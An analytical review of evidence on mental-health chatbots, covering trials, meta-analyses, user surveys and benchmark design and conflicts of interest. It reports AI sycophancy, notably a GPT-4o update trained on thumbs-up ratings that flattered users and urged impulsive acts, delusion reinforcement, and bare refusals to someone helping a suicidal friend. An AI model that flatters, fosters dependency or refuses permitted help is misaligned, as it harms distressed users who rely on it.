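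People improve without treatment partly because many episodes of depression pass, and partly because they are often first measured when they feel worse than usual. Someone whose depression score usually moves between 6 and 14 is more likely to look for help during a bad fortnight, and would meet a study's cut-off of 10 only then. Their next score will probably be lower whatever they do, an effect called regression to the mean.

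Comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list deals with both problems, but not with the effect of expecting to get better, because people know whether they got the chatbot and fill in the questionnaires themselves. Comparing the chatbot with another chatbot or a self-help workbook is a stricter test, because everyone gets something that might help.

### Trials of chatbots as treatment

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, reports that the trial included 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Participants either used Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions only 106 people, probably the number who got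 the chatbot.

Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%. People on the waiting list also improved, but by less, so only part of the 51% was due to Therabot.

Clinicians monitored the Therabot trial and could step in. This was the responsible way to run it, but it means the trial tested a chatbot with clinicians standing by, which few people using an app at home have. The public also couldn't download Therabot.

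#### A purpose-built chatbot against ChatGPT

If a purpose-built chatbot beats a waiting list, a general-purpose one might too. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. It randomly assigned 147 adults to no treatment, ordinary ChatGPT, or ChatMind, a therapy app that helps users look for small practical steps. People in the two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

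The figures below are effect sizes (Cohen's d) compared with no treatment. All of them favour the chatbots.

| Measure | ChatMind | ChatGPT | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 | 0.44 | Yes, both |
| Depression severity and impairment (ODSIS) | 0.25 | 0.12 | No |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 | 0.27 | No |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 | 0.20 | No |

Both chatbots seemed to reduce depression on the PHQ-9, but the effects were smaller and could easily be due to chance on a second scale that also measures how much depression interferes with life. Quoting only the PHQ-9 result would make the trial sound more conclusive than it was. The comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment was also exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran.

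ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, so the trial doesn't support the idea that people need a special product to get a short-term benefit. The two may still differ, because with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could easily have missed a difference of up to about half a standard deviation.

Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. These figures are rough, because the researchers could see only whether ChatMind users had started a session and relied on ChatGPT users to confirm their own sessions. Kuta and colleagues sensibly kept everyone in their original group for the main analysis. Analyzing only the people who finished would have compared the most persistent ChatMind users with a broader set of ChatGPT users.

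The researchers recruited participants through online advertisements, emails and a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the participants were not typical patients. ChatMind had an automated detector that directed people in crisis to helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on any safeguards built into ChatGPT. The researchers reported no adverse events. For the 104 people who had a chatbot, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the rate of such events.

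The trial ran between November 2024 and February 2025, mostly with GPT-4o. By the time the results came out in April 2026, OpenAI had replaced that model several times.

#### A comparison with workbooks

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers assigned 540 adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression to either Limbic Care, an app that uses generative AI to personalise CBT material, or PDF workbooks like those that services often hand out. Some of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the app.

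If app users recover faster than people using a workbook, it can't be only because they were doing something about their problems, since both groups were. But the trial mainly tested whether people engage more with the AI version. People who spend longer with a therapy exercise may benefit more from it, or they may just find it more entertaining.

#### What the trials show together

In March 2026, Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* that pooled 39 randomised trials of chatbots, as SmarterArticles reports. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. If scores vary about as much as they usually do in such samples, 0.31 is between 1.5 and 2 points on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would end up less depressed than a randomly chosen person from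 the control group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

That is a small benefit, but a free product that can reach millions of people doesn't need a large effect to be worth having. The true effect may be even smaller, which is a more serious worry. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in. They also found signs that some trials with disappointing depression results had never been published.

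The benefit for anxiety is particularly doubtful. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.40 for depression across ten studies but almost zero for anxiety across eight. The confidence interval for anxiety excludes any benefit larger than about 0.15. This review covered only CBT chatbots and had far fewer participants than Sohn's, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two.

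Pooled results also combine trials of older, rule-based chatbots with trials of newer ones that use language models. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* that few studies have compared the two directly. Kuta and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of chatbots for young people in which only three studies tested a generative one. An average over all these trials is therefore a poor guide to how today's ChatGPT affects someone with depression.

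It is also unclear whether the benefit lasts. A 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues, cited by SmarterArticles, found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up. Feeling better for three weeks still matters to a person who is depressed. But many users talk to a chatbot for much longer than that, and no trial has followed them for years.

### Why these trials can't establish crisis safety

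A trial with a few hundred participants can detect a change in average symptoms, because every participant has a symptom score. But almost none of them will attempt suicide during the trial, even if the chatbot raises that risk, so a trial this size can't reliably show whether it does.

Suppose that 0.5% of people like the participants attempt suicide each year, and that a badly designed chatbot doubles this to 1%. Among 106 people who use it for four weeks, researchers would expect 0.08 attempts instead of 0.04, so they would almost certainly see none in either case. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, a four-week trial would need about 61,000 people in each group. A year-long trial would need about 4,700 in each, if nobody dropped out.

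Trials also tend to exclude the people most likely to have a crisis. This is ethically reasonable, since few researchers would want to put a suicidal person on a waiting list or leave them with an untested chatbot. But the results then show only how the chatbot affects people at lower risk. A maker who advertises a "clinically tested" product to everyone is applying those results to the kind of people the trial excluded.

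Crises can still come up in studies that exclude high-risk people at the start. The 2025 study of Ash described below excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, but the safety system flagged 76 sessions for possible crisis content. Those sessions provide some evidence about how Ash responds, but they come from people who had passed a screening, which most users of general-purpose chatbots never go through.

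### Trials of everyday use and loneliness

Most people who use ChatGPT aren't looking for treatment, so a second group of trials asks what ordinary use does to them.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a randomised study of about 1,000 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to end the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

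The researchers randomised the type of conversation, but participants decided how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely. The study also had no group without ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach by taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses to help them comply.

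The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported seeing more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked ChatGPT for. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. People who had used ChatGPT for longer before the study benefited more from the break, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not.

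These results are plausible, but the effect is small and fairly uncertain. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 0.19. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while those in the control group got less than $6, and this difference in pay might have affected how participants felt about the two weeks. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or wider psychological well-being.

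The trial also doesn't show whether someone should stop confiding in ChatGPT. Only 3.2% of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have enrolled. A fortnight without a chatbot could have quite different effects on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

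### Studies without a control group

#### The Ash cohort

Before the safety audit of Ash described earlier, Slingshot, the company behind it, had studied whether users' symptoms improved. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults who had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety at the start. Two of the four authors worked for Slingshot, a third was an adviser who held shares in it, and the fourth had research funding from it.

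| | Start | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 305 | 218 | 160 |
| Average PHQ-9 (depression) | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Average GAD-7 (anxiety) | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

Depression scores fell by about 5 points on average, which is enough to matter to patients. Users also reported less loneliness and more contact with other people, which somewhat eases the concern that Ash would replace their friends. But a statistical model placed 48% of participants in a group of "non-responders".

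The before-and-after effect for depression was 0.93, three times the 0.31 in Sohn's meta-analysis. Sohn's figure compares chatbot users with a control group, while Ash's includes improvement that would have happened anyway. That improvement could be large, because the Ash study admitted only people whose scores were high when they joined, and regression to the mean is strongest in groups selected this way. At the start, 24% of participants were also in psychotherapy and 36% were taking psychiatric medication.

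Hull and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they can't rule out natural recovery or a placebo effect. They argue that their results exceed the 12.5% remission rate for untreated depression. But remission means that symptoms have almost disappeared. Many more people get somewhat better without reaching that point, and the 12.5% figure leaves out this partial improvement, which might contribute to an average fall of 5 points.

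Dropout is another problem. The study included only users who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it excluded anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and quit. By week 6, 87 of the 305 participants had stopped answering. Of the 218 who remained, 5 (2.3%) had become more depressed, which the researchers compare favourably with a 12% deterioration rate on waiting lists. Ash's rate would also be 12% if 32 of the 87 dropouts had got worse. That may be unlikely, since it is more than a third of them, but people who are getting worse are often more likely to stop answering.

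People who used Ash more tended to improve more. Ash may have helped them, but people who were already recovering may have had more energy to use it. The same problem affects the working alliance, which the researchers first measured after two weeks. By then, some users had already begun to feel better and may have credited Ash.

The study's safety results were good but limited. Clinicians judged that the system had escalated all 76 flagged sessions correctly, and they found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions. By the rule of three, up to 0.25% of sessions could still have contained a missed crisis. That is about 19 of the roughly 7,400 unflagged sessions, which would put the detector's sensitivity as low as 80%. The study also excluded people with acute suicidality, psychosis and severe substance use, and the researchers say the results can't be extended to these groups.

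#### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) is much larger but has less to do with mental health treatment. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with data on how they used Claude. Users rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves.

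How much people used Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of these ratings, even among the heaviest users. People who used it deliberately rather than out of habit tended to score higher on all four. The correlation was strongest for self-knowledge (0.36) and weakest for life satisfaction (0.17). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation they account for, about 13% and 3%.

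Anthropic describes these as associations and doesn't claim that deliberate use improves well-being. A person who feels in control of their life will probably use Claude deliberately, as they do most things. People also rated both their habits and their well-being in the same survey, so someone in a good mood might have rated everything more highly.

Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months, but people felt slightly less capable, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale overall and 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds. About one in four of these young adults thought AI had weakened one of their skills, as Faisal reports, compared with 7% of those aged 45 or older. Anthropic found that increased use of Claude did not explain the decline and suggested that September, when many young people start a course or a job, might have played a part. A comparison group of young people who don't use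 AI would have helped to test this.

Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said it would have been fairly easy to use validated scales. Without them, nobody can compare the results with the PHQ-9 scores from trials or judge how many participants were depressed.

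The study provides little evidence about people in crisis. If OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT also held for Claude, a sample of 2,192 would include about three people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. People in crisis might also be among the least likely to answer a survey about how their life is going.

By contrast, Faisal mentions another observational study, led by Harvard and dated January 2026, in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. Neither study was designed to show whether depressed people turn to AI more often or AI makes some people depressed.

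### Where the 16% figure comes from

Articles about mental health chatbots often state that only 16% of those built on language models have undergone rigorous clinical testing. SmarterArticles traced the figure to the start of *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, an April 2026 paper that cites a 2025 review by Yining Hua and colleagues in *World Psychiatry* for it.

Hua and colleagues examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots published between 2020 and 2024. They sorted the studies by whether they checked that the chatbot worked technically, tried it with a small group of users, or tested whether it improved symptoms. Of the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% tested for symptom improvement and 77% were still at an early stage of validation. Across all 160 studies, which included older rule-based chatbots, 47% tested for symptom improvement.

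The 16% is a share of published studies, so it doesn't measure how many products have been tested or how many users have a chatbot with evidence behind it. A single popular chatbot could appear in ten studies, while hundreds of apps appear in none. SmarterArticles argues that the share of tested products must be even lower because most commercial apps never reach the academic literature, which is probably right.

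The figure is also out of date, because the review stops at 2024, before the Therabot trial and later work. The low share partly reflected how new language-model chatbots were, since researchers normally test whether something works technically before they run a clinical trial, though companies had already released the products to the public.

A different 16% sometimes appears in the same discussions. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, of which 16.0% included any statistical testing. That figure describes tests of AI models in general, not clinical trials.

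#### A review of harms

Research on harm is no more advanced. For an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues searched five databases, found 3,137 potentially relevant papers, and kept 119 that dealt with mental health harms from language-model chatbots. From these they listed 22 types of harm in five categories.

The list can help researchers decide what to look for in a trial, where "adverse events" has often meant only what participants happened to report. It doesn't show how common any of the harms are. According to SmarterArticles, the reviewers called the conceptual work on harms speculative. They concluded that it remains unclear how often false information, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users. A harm that appears in 30 papers may be no more common than one that appears in two, since researchers tend to write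 about the same few alarming cases.

### Do better test scores lead to better outcomes?

None of these trials or cohorts links a chatbot's benchmark score to its users' later symptoms. DistressBench, VERA-MH and K-Bench compare their scores with clinicians' judgements, which is a reasonable start, but a reply that clinicians like may not help the person who receives it.

Hull and colleagues came close to testing whether higher benchmark scores go with better outcomes, because they both tracked a cohort of Ash users with questionnaires and ran a benchmark on the chatbot. They gave the model ten prompts describing situations such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts, generated 100 replies to each, and found that 87.7% were appropriate. But they had only one score for one chatbot, so they couldn't compare outcomes at different scores. The benchmark also dealt largely with problems that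 had kept people out of the cohort, so it tested Ash's replies to a different group of people from the one the questionnaires tracked.

GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot that reduces users' symptoms will always handle crises safely. It reinforced delusions or mania in most of its conversations with Transluce's simulated users. Yet in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, people who talked to ChatGPT when it mostly ran on GPT-4o became less depressed than people who got no treatment. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times, so these may not have been identical models. But even a single model could cheer up many mildly depressed people and seriously harm a few who are losing touch with reality. An average symptom score would mostly reflect the first group, while a crisis benchmark would reflect only the second.

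Some researchers have begun to link what happens in chats to users' symptom scores. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) combines the donated chats of 766 people with their answers to the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A language model labelled features of the chats, including whether ChatGPT flattered the user or directed them to professional help. The researchers compared the 195 people who scored 10 or more with the 571 who scored lower.

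This is closer to what a benchmark would need, because it relates the chatbot's behaviour to a real person's symptoms. But each person's symptoms come from a single survey, so a difference between the groups could mean that flattery makes people depressed or that depressed people write things that prompt the chatbot to flatter them. The researchers also treat the labels as exploratory, because nobody has validated them as clinical measures.

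*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) uses chats from 3,953 Ash users to estimate the PHQ-9 scores they had reported before their first conversation. If such estimates became accurate enough, a company could track symptoms without sending questionnaires, and fewer people would drop out of follow-up. But a chatbot that steers people towards cheerful topics could lower their estimated scores without helping them, so someone would still have to ask users how they were.

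To test directly whether benchmark scores predict how much users improve, a trial would need many people using several chatbots with different scores. If two chatbots differed in their effect on depression by 0.1 standard deviations, or about half a point on the PHQ-9, the trial would need roughly 1,600 people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The randomised trials of chatbots for depression in Sohn's meta-analysis had about 7,400 participants in total.

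## What the metrics reward, and whose priorities they reflect

No study has yet shown that people do better with a chatbot that scores better, so companies and researchers pick their metrics for other reasons. Some metrics are easy to compute, some help a company defend itself or grow, and some let testers compare models. The metrics may reflect developers' priorities more than patients' needs. The evidence for this is stronger for what developers choose to measure than for how they score it.

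### What six common metrics count

Most metrics serve more than one interest. The last column gives the main ones.

| Metric | What it counts | A poor reply that would score well | Interest it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Risky requests the chatbot declined | "I can't discuss this", sent to someone asking how to help a suicidal friend | Legal exposure |
| Crisis line given | Replies that include a crisis number | The number, pasted under a reply agreeing that things are hopeless | Legal exposure, some clinical care |
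| Compliance with a company taxonomy | Replies that follow the company's own written policy | A bland reply with nothing forbidden in it | Legal exposure, comparing one company's models |
| Rubric score | Criteria met, usually weighted | A very long reply that covers everything, sent to someone too distressed to read it | Clinical care, comparability |
| User rating | Thumbs-up, stars or survey answers | Flattery | Product growth |
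| Retention | Whether users come back | Any reply that makes the user rely on the chatbot instead of friends | Product growth |

The legal interest is easiest to see in referrals to crisis lines. OpenAI cited ChatGPT's referrals in its defence against Adam Raine's parents, and California will soon require operators of companion chatbots to report theirs. A company therefore has good reasons to count referrals even if it never learns whether anyone called. The count still has some value, because a person who calls may benefit whatever the company's motive for referring them.

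A refusal can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compares 20 models on 610 mental health conversations and reports that two of them refused measurably often. It grades replies against criteria written by physicians, so a refusal that offers no other help should score low, though the same reply would get full marks on a test made up of dangerous requests.

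Company taxonomies have a different limitation. In October 2025, OpenAI announced reductions in non-compliant replies. These figures help its engineers judge whether a new version follows the company's policy better than the old one, but outsiders can't use them to compare ChatGPT with Claude, because Anthropic measures Claude against different rules.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot. She lost her job three weeks ago, hasn't told her husband, and has started to think about ending her life. The replies and numbers below are invented.

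- Reply A opens with the number of the 988 crisis line, adds that a chatbot can't help with suicidal thoughts, and stops.
- Reply B acknowledges the suicidal thoughts warmly. It tells her that anyone would feel this way, that she doesn't owe her husband an explanation yet, and that she can keep chatting all night. It gives no crisis line.
- Reply C is brisker. It asks whether she is safe tonight, suggests waking her husband, offers to help her find the words, and ends with the 988 number.

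| Metric | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the crisis line appears | First sentence | Nowhere | Last sentence | A, C, B |
| Clinicians' rubric | 47% | 36% | 86% | C, A, B |
| Her rating that night, out of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Messages she sends in the next week | 9 | 60 | 3 | B, A, C |

The rubric gives 18 points for the crisis line, 15 for recognising suicidal thoughts, 15 for asking about her safety, 12 for suggesting someone to be with and 10 for warmth. Reply A earns 33 of the 70 points, B earns 25 and C earns 60.

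A company would prefer A if it wanted proof that it had warned her, or B if it wanted her to come back. All three might pass a check for forbidden content, although B could violate OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance.

Reply C scores highest on the rubric but lowest on message count. She may have written so little because she told her husband and had less need of a chatbot, because the question about her safety put her off, or because she was in hospital after a suicide attempt. The message count would be the same in each case. Reply B might even have helped her, if feeling understood got her through the night. To find out which reply helped, someone would have to ask her later.

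### When user approval shaped the model

Giving user ratings more influence over a model can make it more sycophantic, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, released on 25 April 2025. The updated chatbot was noticeably more inclined to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

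OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Late in training, a model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

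The checks before release had mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

This is strong evidence that training on an approval metric can make a chatbot worse at meeting people's needs. It also shows why a second approval metric is a poor safeguard. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and the training had just made the model better at producing replies people like.

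OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to test for sycophancy directly. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it used feedback and cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. That October, OpenAI published new benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. A reply like B could fail the emotional reliance benchmark even if the user enjoyed it.

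OpenAI also said in its August statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That's a reasonable inference about someone who uses it to write code, but a lonely person who comes back every day may be getting real help or may have stopped looking for help elsewhere. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that an internal OpenAI memo had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The people who set such a target may sincerely want users to be well, but dependent and healthy users count equally toward it.

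OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) states that the aim is for models to respond with care across a wide range of needs and to put people's safety and well-being first. The accompanying benchmark is an attempt to score how well models meet that aim.

### Benchmarks written by developers

#### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it on 23 September 2026. The company argued that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria set in advance, which left a gap in testing more ordinary conversations, such as those about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or how to support someone else.

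DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news item, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. That is about four criteria per conversation, compared with 6 to 20 in DistressBench. With fewer criteria, a model gains less by covering every possible point, but one badly chosen criterion distorts the score more.

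Fear of lawsuits alone can't easily explain the wider scope, since few people would sue over a mediocre answer about work stress. A clinical motive could explain it, because most people who talk to ChatGPT about their feelings aren't in an emergency. A commercial motive could too, because a chatbot that handles everyday worries well will attract more people who have them. Both motives would lead OpenAI to build much the same benchmark, so the benchmark isn't evidence for one over the other.

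OpenAI used MentalHealthBench in its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published two weeks later. The card has one section on the benchmark and another on adversarial simulated users.

Other companies may adopt MentalHealthBench too. According to *HealthBench-Psych*, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, already report results on HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of general medical conversations. If the same happens with MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's decisions about which criteria to include and how to weight them will influence how its competitors train their models. A shared test would make companies' scores easier to compare, but any gap in what it measures would affect all the companies using it.

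#### MindEval

Sword Health, a digital health company, built MindEval to test skill in therapy. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, had 12 models play the clinician with 50 simulated patients, for 20 messages per conversation. An LLM judge then read each whole transcript and gave 1 to 6 points in each of five areas:

- clinical accuracy and competence
- ethical and professional conduct
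- understanding the patient and adapting to them
- building a working relationship
- avoiding faults typical of AI, such as wordiness and stock phrases

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 3.83, ahead of GLM-4.6 (3.76), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60). Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the pattern across the five areas is still informative. The best score for ethical conduct was 4.58, compared with 3.11 for avoiding AI faults. In *Inside MindEval*, Pombal attributes the high conduct scores to developers having trained most leading models hard on boundaries and respectful language, so the models did best in an area their developers already cared about.

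The psychologists who rated some of the transcripts had complaints that a safety check would miss. One said the chatbot kept patients in their comfort zone and avoided deeper emotional work. Another thought most of the conversations encouraged dependency, because the chatbot supplied all the solutions without first asking what the patient had in mind.

MindEval and DistressBench also reward different styles. When Pombal and colleagues told the models to keep each reply to a few sentences, the average MindEval score rose. The same instruction would probably lower scores on DistressBench, which tends to favour long replies. A developer who tuned a model for one test could easily make it worse on the other.

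Pombal and colleagues conclude from MindEval that even leading models are "likely unsuitable for mental health applications", while Vowels and colleagues conclude from K-Bench that current models "can perform remarkably well" in high-risk conversations. Newer models explain some of the difference, and the marking explains some too. MindEval reserves scores of 5 and 6 for exceptional work that even good therapists rarely achieve on every point, and describes 3 to 4 as acceptable with notable limitations. Pombal and colleagues didn't test human therapists, so we can't tell whether a score of 3.83 is far below an ordinary therapist's or close to it.

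MindEval leaves out patients at imminent risk. An early version had a category for crisis management, but the models either all responded safely or refused to take part, so the category didn't help rank them. Dropping it made sense for comparing models, but patients need a chatbot to handle a crisis well whether or not its competitors do. VERA-MH and K-Bench have since found plenty of variation in how chatbots follow up on suicide risk, which suggests that MindEval's early category was too crude to detect it.

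#### ImpactBench

University researchers led from the MIT Media Lab have tried a broader approach. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, combines 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, covering learning, relationships, physical health and money as well as emotional health. Outside experts can submit metrics if they justify them with published research or other evidence.

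Each metric covers a behaviour defined as good or bad for the user. A simulated user talks with the model, and an LLM judge decides whether the behaviour occurred. A majority of expert raters agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed (kappa = 0.667).

Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided the bad ones only 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength. The models did worst at helping people learn and build their own skills. A company has less legal or commercial reason to test this than to test how its model responds to a suicidal user.

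Independent researchers also have to make choices that affect the results. ImpactBench's rankings shifted with the user's age, the benchmark and the weights. As an invented example, suppose model X shows 75% of the good behaviours and avoids 40% of the bad ones, while model Y shows 65% and avoids 60%. With equal weights, Y scores higher, by 62.5 to 57.5. If good behaviours count three times as much as bad ones, X scores higher for the same replies, by about 66 to 64.

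ImpactBench uses simulated users, so despite its name, it doesn't measure the impact on any human. It is still a process metric, though it covers an unusually wide list of behaviours.

### Who made the tests, and how their own products scored

The makers of these tests often have something to gain from the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors' replies on HealthBench, and that GPT-4.1 also did the grading. OpenAI had compared GPT-4.1's grades with doctors' grades and found that they agreed about as much as two doctors agree with each other.

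mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) announced another test, mPACT, from a company that says it works directly with leading AI labs. It found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini avoid harm but need to offer more support in high-risk conversations. Testers without such clients have found much the same.

| Test | Makers and their ties | Results for affiliated products |
|---|---|---|
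| HealthBench | OpenAI | OpenAI's models beat doctors' replies in 2025 |
| DistressBench | Scale AI, in which Meta holds 49% | Meta's models came first, second, third and last |
| MindEval | Sword Health, which builds its own mental health models | Sword tested none of its own |
| VERA-MH | Spring Health, a mental health care company | Its ten-model comparison covered general-purpose models |
| Published tests rerun on Ash | Slingshot, Ash's maker, employs four of the six authors | Ash gave fewer harmful replies overall, but also fewer direct answers |
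| DelusionEval | Stanford-led team, with OpenAI and Google among its funders | GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o |

Meta owns almost half of Scale, the company that ranked Meta's models first on DistressBench. The stake cost about $14.3 billion and carries no voting rights. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new Superintelligence Labs.

Readers of the news coverage may not have learned this. The key findings in Voss (2026), *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies whose models failed, but not Meta. The headline also presents a share of conversations as a share of chatbots. When a resource was missed, it usually wasn't a crisis line.

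Still, a good score doesn't prove bias, because a company that listens to clinicians and fixes what they criticise should also do well on clinicians' tests, including its own. A Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last, but this is weak evidence that the ranking is fair, since the model is old enough that its score probably matters little to the company. A better reason to trust the ranking is that its top five held up without a Meta model among the judges.

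Pombal and colleagues tested whether models favour their own replies by changing which model acted as judge. When GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, GPT-5's rank improved in 72% of conversations, by an average of 1.6 places. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Gemini's rank fell slightly. A model may therefore favour its own replies, but we can't assume that it does.

Sword left its own models out of MindEval, which avoided the suspicion that a win would have raised. Low scores for other models could still help Sword, because it is building a specialised alternative. But Pombal also gives a good reason for a developer to write a test. Sword couldn't improve its models without a way to measure them.

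Some companies want their tests to become standards. When Spring Health announced VERA-MH, it promised that the test would set a new standard for the industry. The therapist epachesky writes in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* that by April 2026 a wellness app called Flourish was claiming the highest VERA-MH score as a sign of its safety. This gives Flourish's competitors a reason to tune their products for the test, whether or not that makes the products safer.

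### How well the usual defences hold up

Having clinicians write the criteria protects against obvious mistakes and is much better than leaving the job to engineers. But the chatbot's developer still chooses the clinicians, the questions they answer and how to turn their answers into a score.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. In MindEval's validation study, pairs of psychologists who compared two chatbots with the same patient picked the same winner 53% to 76% of the time, depending on the pair, when guessing would give 50%. epachesky notes that only ten clinicians in total checked the judges for MindEval and VERA-MH. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians disagreed most over replies that one considered potentially very harmful and another considered best practice. A larger group, like the one behind MentalHealthBench, reduces the influence of any one person's views but doesn't change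 who sets the questions.

Releasing data and code is a stronger defence, as HealthBench shows. Outside researchers used a language model to screen its 5,000 conversations for mental health content. Clinicians then reviewed the selection without knowing that the researchers had mixed in conversations that didn't belong. This left 610 conversations, or 12.2% of the original set. Judges from different companies ranked the 20 models almost identically, which is good evidence that HealthBench's results don't depend on an OpenAI judge. The best models were statistically tied, so a company can't credibly use this test to claim that its chatbot is the best for mental health.

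The researchers could do this only because OpenAI had published HealthBench. But they graded against OpenAI's original criteria, so their work can't show whether OpenAI chose to reward the right things. Publishing the benchmark also lets any developer train a model on it.

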